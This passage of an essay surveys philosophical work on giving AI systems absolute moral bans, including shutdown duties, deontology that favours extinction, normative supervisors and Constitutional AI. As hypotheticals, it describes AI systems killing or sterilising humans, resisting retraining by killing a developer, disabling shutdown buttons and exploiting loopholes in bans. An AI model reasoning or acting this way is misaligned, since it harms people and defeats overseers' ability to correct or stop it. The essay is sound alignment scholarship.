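Banning an act also means developers don't have to give the system false beliefs. Barrington imagines future beings that turn resources into happiness so efficiently that the resources that make 100 humans happy could make a million of these beings ten times as happy. A system that maximised happiness could produce 100,000 times as much by replacing us. Developers could train it to believe that humans are worth more than any number of such beings, but a capable system would draw further conclusions from that belief. It might conclude that our DNA explains our special value, and replace us with creatures that have human DNA but feel nothing. A system with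 a ban can accept that replacing us would produce more value and still refuse.

Another reason to install the ban in advance is that systems that learn by trial and error sometimes try actions that look worse than the best one they know. A system shouldn't learn that mass killing is forbidden by trying it, and practising in a simulation helps only as far as the simulation resembles the world. Barrington adds that a constraint built in from the start should protect a system from learning harmful behaviour from bad data, as Microsoft's chatbot Tay did when it learned racism from the people it talked to.

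### What a banned plan leaves behind

Barrington claims these benefits only for a ban that is "well-articulated". A system forbidden only from killing people might instead make their lives so miserable that they kill themselves.

His own argument makes this problem more serious, because if a system that favours mass killing is almost certainly misaligned, then banning the killing leaves a misaligned system that will move on to its next plan. A system with the goal of replacing humans could do so without killing anyone, by stopping them from having children. So anyone who discovers that a system favours mass killing should shut it down, and the ban is mainly useful for giving them time to do that.

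Barrington thinks absolute duties can also help with shutting an AI system down. Researchers had tried to design a system that maximises expected value but assigns equal value to its shutdown button being pressed or not. If it valued one outcome more, it would have a reason to press the button itself or to disable it, and making the two values exactly equal is nearly impossible. An absolutist system can prefer to stay on if it has duties not to interfere with the button and to comply when somebody presses it. Barrington accepts that the system would look for loopholes in these duties too. Developers would still have to state them precisely and make sure that training instils them.

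### How a theory about harm can favour extinction

Developers who worry about gaps in a short ban might write down a whole moral theory instead. D'Alessandro (2024), in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, argues that this could be dangerous even if the system followed the theory perfectly. One of the theories he examines is moderate deontology, which holds that the reasons against harming are much stronger than the reasons for benefiting, though not infinitely stronger. It forbids killing one person to save one other but may permit killing one to save a million. An argument against having children follows from it:

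1. Having a child causes someone to exist who will feel both pain and pleasure.
2. Causing pain is a way of harming, and causing pleasure is a way of benefiting.
3. A harmful act is wrong unless its benefits are dramatically greater than its harms.
4. For the person created, the expected benefits of being alive are not dramatically greater than the harms.
5. So having children is wrong.

The philosopher David Benatar reached the same conclusion from the claim that most lives are very bad, which the version above doesn't need. Suppose a life contains 30 units of pleasure and 10 of pain. Creating that life is wrong if the benefits must be at least five times the harms, because 30 is less than 50, but it is permissible if they only have to be twice the harms. D'Alessandro considers weakening the theory this way, but points out that it then starts to look like consequentialism.

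The third step is the easiest to deny. It is plausible when an act harms one person to benefit another, as on the footbridge, but less plausible when the act harms and benefits the same person, as when a dentist hurts a patient to save her tooth. A defender could answer that the patient consents and a future child can't. D'Alessandro notes that philosophers have also derived the conclusion from theories based on consent.

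A related argument by Mogensen and MacAskill implies that we should do almost nothing. Driving to the shops slightly changes when other people conceive, so different children come to exist, and the driver partly causes everything those children suffer. If she stayed at home, she would only be allowing harm. D'Alessandro accepts a reply by Unruh, who holds that when an act doesn't raise anyone's risk of harm in advance, the reason against doing harm is no stronger than the reason against allowing it. This answers the driving argument, because that argument depends on the difference between doing and allowing harm. The five-step argument depends on the difference between harms and benefits, so Unruh's reply doesn't clearly answer it.

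A system that accepted the five steps might just refuse to help anyone create new people, but its developers would probably replace it if it kept refusing requests. D'Alessandro worries about a system that expects people to use it, or a later version of it, to create vast numbers of beings, for example by settling other galaxies. If it aimed to commit as few wrongs as possible over its lifetime, it might kill or disable about 10 billion people to avoid helping to create 10²³ new beings. If its theory ruled that out, it might still consider nonlethal sterilisation permissible, or persuade a few leaders that humanity should die out.

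Most people who reached such a conclusion would take it as evidence against the theory. D'Alessandro agrees, but says we can't rely on an AI system to do the same. This is an argument for giving the system some access to human judgements about cases, since people reject the theory because of those judgements.

A theory that doesn't add up deaths is no safer. Some of its defenders would toss a weighted coin to choose between a larger and a smaller group. Given a choice between the death of everyone and the death of half of humanity, they would choose extinction one time in three.

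All of these dangers come from general theories. A bare rule against killing people doesn't imply that having children is wrong. But adding the bare rule to a dangerous theory only partly solves the problem. D'Alessandro thinks it is unclear what a system should do if its theory requires it to promote extinction and the added rule forbids this. Ranking the rule strictly above the theory would settle the conflict, but the system would still have a strong incentive to find gaps in the rule.

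### Killing one to prevent five killings

Suppose a system can prevent five murders only by killing one innocent person. Whether it should kill that person depends on what its developers meant by the ban on killing. They may have meant to limit what the system does now, or to instruct it to reduce the number of killings. That instruction could cover only the system's own killings or everybody's. The table gives each rule's verdict, first when other people will commit the five murders and then when the system itself will commit them later unless it kills someone now.

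| Rule | Others will kill five | The system will later kill five |
|---|---|---|
| Do not kill | refuse | refuse |
| Keep your own killings to a minimum | refuse | kill |
| Keep all killings to a minimum | kill | kill |

Most deontologists think their rules bind each agent separately, which excludes the last row. They disagree about the other two rows, and D'Alessandro names several philosophers who defend the middle one. His example of a system that kills 10 billion people to avoid committing worse acts itself depends on that middle row.

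Under the middle row, an AI system would also have a reason to resist its developers. Suppose it learns that they plan to retrain it for use in a war. If it regards the retrained version as its future self, it might kill a developer now to prevent many killings later. Under the first row, it would refuse to kill the developer. Barrington's duty not to interfere with the shutdown button also needs to be read as in the first row. If the system only had to minimise its interference, it could disable the button once to avoid tampering with it ten times.

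The obvious drawback of the first row is that five people die instead of one. Some philosophers also find it puzzling, and ask why everyone shouldn't prefer a world with fewer killings if killing is so terrible. Developers can choose the first row without answering that question. A system that follows it doesn't have to predict murders correctly, and nobody can manipulate the system with a threat like the one Foot described.

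### What human judgements add to a written rule

*Hybrid Approaches for Moral Value Alignment in AI Agents*, by Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023), uses Isaac Asimov's science fiction to show why written rules need interpretation. Under his first law, a robot should not harm a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm, but nobody has defined "harm" for every situation a general-purpose robot might meet. Rules can also conflict. In one of Asimov's stories, a robot stands still because moving in either direction would make it more likely to break one of its laws, and its human colleagues end up in great danger.

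Developers who write down the rule "Do not kill innocent people" would also have to decide whether it covers switching off a dying patient's ventilator, or turning a trolley towards someone. Listing every exception would be difficult, because people recognise far more than anyone has managed to write down. A model trained on judgements can learn some exceptions that nobody thought to state, as Delphi did when it judged that killing a bear to save a child is acceptable.

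This suggests that human judgements could settle the rule's scope and the developers could write down its stringency. The developers would need to ask people Nichols and Mallon's other question, whether an act breaks a rule, rather than whether it is wrong. If they ask whether it is wrong, some people will say no because it saves a million lives, and the model will learn that the rule doesn't cover such acts. The learned scope would then include an exception for large benefits, which the written stringency was meant to prevent.

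A written rule also gives the system something to cite when it refuses. Knoks and Slavkovik, in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, observe that an agent trained on human feedback can justify a decision only by the fact that it maximised the reward. They also note that right and wrong, unlike good and bad, don't come in degrees, which helps explain why a reward model has no score that means "forbidden".

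### A supervisor that removes options

Tennant and colleagues recommend hybrid methods, in which developers state some moral principles and the system learns the rest from experience. In one of their case studies, a program called a normative supervisor checks a learning agent's possible actions against written norms at each step and returns a shorter list. The agent then chooses from that list using what it has learned.

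A warehouse robot, for example, might be able to drive straight on, turn or stop, under a norm that forbids driving into a space where somebody is standing. If a worker steps in front of it, the supervisor removes the option of driving straight on. The robot can't choose that option whatever the reward, so the norm is a real prohibition. When every option breaks some norm, the supervisor returns a relaxed list, which avoids the deadlock in Asimov's story. Its norms are written in a logic that allows exceptions, so one norm can override another.

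The method depends on the supervisor recognising the forbidden act. A supervisor can easily tell that a robot is about to drive into somebody if the robot's sensors work. Recognising that an email will lead to a death several steps later is much harder, and the supervisor would need a learned model to do it, with the gaps that such models have.

Other hybrid methods are less strict than they sound. Tennant and colleagues describe a "deontological" reward for agents playing the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. The agent loses a fixed amount, ξ, whenever it defects against someone who cooperated in the previous round. If this penalty is its only reward, the agent gains nothing by breaking the norm. But if developers also reward it for winning points, whether the penalty deters defection depends on the value they choose for ξ. Against a player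 who cooperates, defecting earns 4 points and cooperating earns 3, so a ξ of 0.5 would be too small to cancel the immediate gain of 1 point, while a ξ of 2 would be large enough.

### How developers put written principles into models

Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, is the case study in which the system learns the most. Developers write principles, such as an instruction to choose the more ethical of two answers. A language model applies these principles to pairs of answers, and its choices train a reward model, which is used to train the final system. The principles came partly from the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights and from companies' terms of service. Tennant and colleagues note that the original work used the principles only to make a model less harmful, and that people can't easily interpret how they change its behaviour.

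This method turns a written principle into comparisons, so the reward model usually learns a finite penalty rather than an absolute prohibition, even if the principle uses the word "never". The same is true of learning from human comparisons, but here the developers decide what the model should prefer through the text they write, instead of relying on raters' opinions.

Developers can also give a model rules in ordinary language, such as "protect people's privacy", an approach that Tennant and colleagues call Model Specs. They caution that this assumes a general ability to reason about what a rule requires, which models may not have. GPT-4 may have failed in this way when it approved the transplant despite Engel's instruction about dignity.

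Developers who put a ban on killing in either kind of document also need to say which row of the table they mean. Asimov's first law mixes two meanings, since its first half limits what the robot itself may do and its second half requires the robot to prevent harm by others. These conflict in the footbridge case, where the first half forbids the push and the second requires it.

### Obeying a rule or caring about it

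Later training can weaken a rule. Suppose developers give a system a fixed ban on harming people and then keep rewarding it for completing tasks. If it finds a plan that satisfies the wording of the ban but harms someone, and nobody notices, the training reinforces that plan. Over time the system could become good at getting round the ban.

Byrnes argues in *Foom & Doom 2* that such a system could want to follow its rules and use its intelligence to do so, rather than follow them grudgingly while looking for loopholes. Someone who cares about honesty, for example, doesn't look for true statements that will mislead people. But *Foom & Doom 2* also argues that, without a conceptual breakthrough, future AI will pursue its goals with no concern for whether people live or die.

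A commenter on the post replied that even a willing system will find loopholes if it has other goals. It looks for plans that achieve all of its goals without breaking the rule, and some of those plans will be strange ones that whoever wrote the rule never considered.

If a system checks plans only against the wording of a rule against killing, it may approve a plan that drives people to suicide. A system that aims to avoid causing deaths has a reason to reject that plan, even though no written rule mentions it. Developers would have to use examples to teach it that aim, so they would still need human judgements.

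An AI system whose goal is for people to live has a reason to give the same goal to any system it builds. If its goal is only to avoid killing anyone itself, it may have no such reason, because it need not count its successor's killings as its own. A ban that limits only the system's own acts would therefore need an additional rule about what it may build.

### Do human verdicts deserve copying?

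Some philosophers think that some of what people say about killing is mistaken, and that we can explain the mistake. In a debunking argument, the explanation is that evolution shaped some of our values without regard to whether they were true. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, compare this reasoning to learning that someone once gave you a pill that makes people believe baobab trees are native to Australia. The trees might still be native to Australia, but you no longer have any justification for thinking so.

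Greene claims that deontological values are less justified than consequentialist ones. His psychological account helps explain why someone might think so, because an emotional alarm triggered by close physical harm could make the push in the footbridge case seem wrong for morally irrelevant reasons. If he is right, a value model trained on people's verdicts would reproduce the alarm's influence on them.

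A developer who accepted this argument about the alarm would still have no reason to discard the whole ban. In the 42-country survey, approval fell when the agent had to use the man's body, and fell further when he also had to push him. The argument applies mainly to the second drop. The developer could train the model to ignore physical force and still keep a rule against using people.

Critics object that debunking arguments would undermine too many beliefs. The belief that pain is bad, which consequentialists depend on, also has an evolutionary history. Dale and Saad name Kahane and Berker among those who discuss whether the arguments extend to other beliefs. Other philosophers think that impartial concern for everyone escapes the problem, because evolution would have favoured selfishness instead.

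Judgements about cases also protect us from bad theories. Each step of the argument against having children seems plausible, but most of us reject the argument because we are more certain that humanity shouldn't die out than we are of the third step. Someone who distrusted all such judgements would lose this protection. A debunker could answer that evolution would make us value our own survival whether or not survival is good. But it would be reckless to let an AI system act on that answer.

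Dale and Saad think AI systems should err towards changing their values too little in response to debunking arguments. A bad response could make almost any powerful system dangerous, while a correct one wouldn't make a dangerous system safe. A system that rightly gave up a prejudice against other species might then give up its concern for friends and family, since both have roots in loyalty to a group. Hiding the arguments wouldn't work for long, because a capable system could find or reconstruct them. Ordinary human ratings are also a poor way to teach the right response, since most raters have no training in the subject and the experts disagree.

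They propose a parliament of AI systems with different moral outlooks that can act only when most or all of its members agree. They suggest a test in which three versions of a model see fabricated evidence that evolution explains away our belief that early death is bad, then vote on whether to kill a person in exchange for a slightly larger budget. If each version has a 10% chance of voting for the killing and their errors are independent, all three will vote for it in one of every 1,000 tests on average. If all three make the same mistake because they come from the same original model, the rate could be as high as one in ten.

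The parliament treats doing nothing as the safe choice. If one member opposed turning the trolley in the switch case, a parliament that required consensus would let five people die, although most people approve of turning it. And if a machine that the parliament had started was about to push a man off a bridge, one vote against stopping the machine would let it push him to his death.
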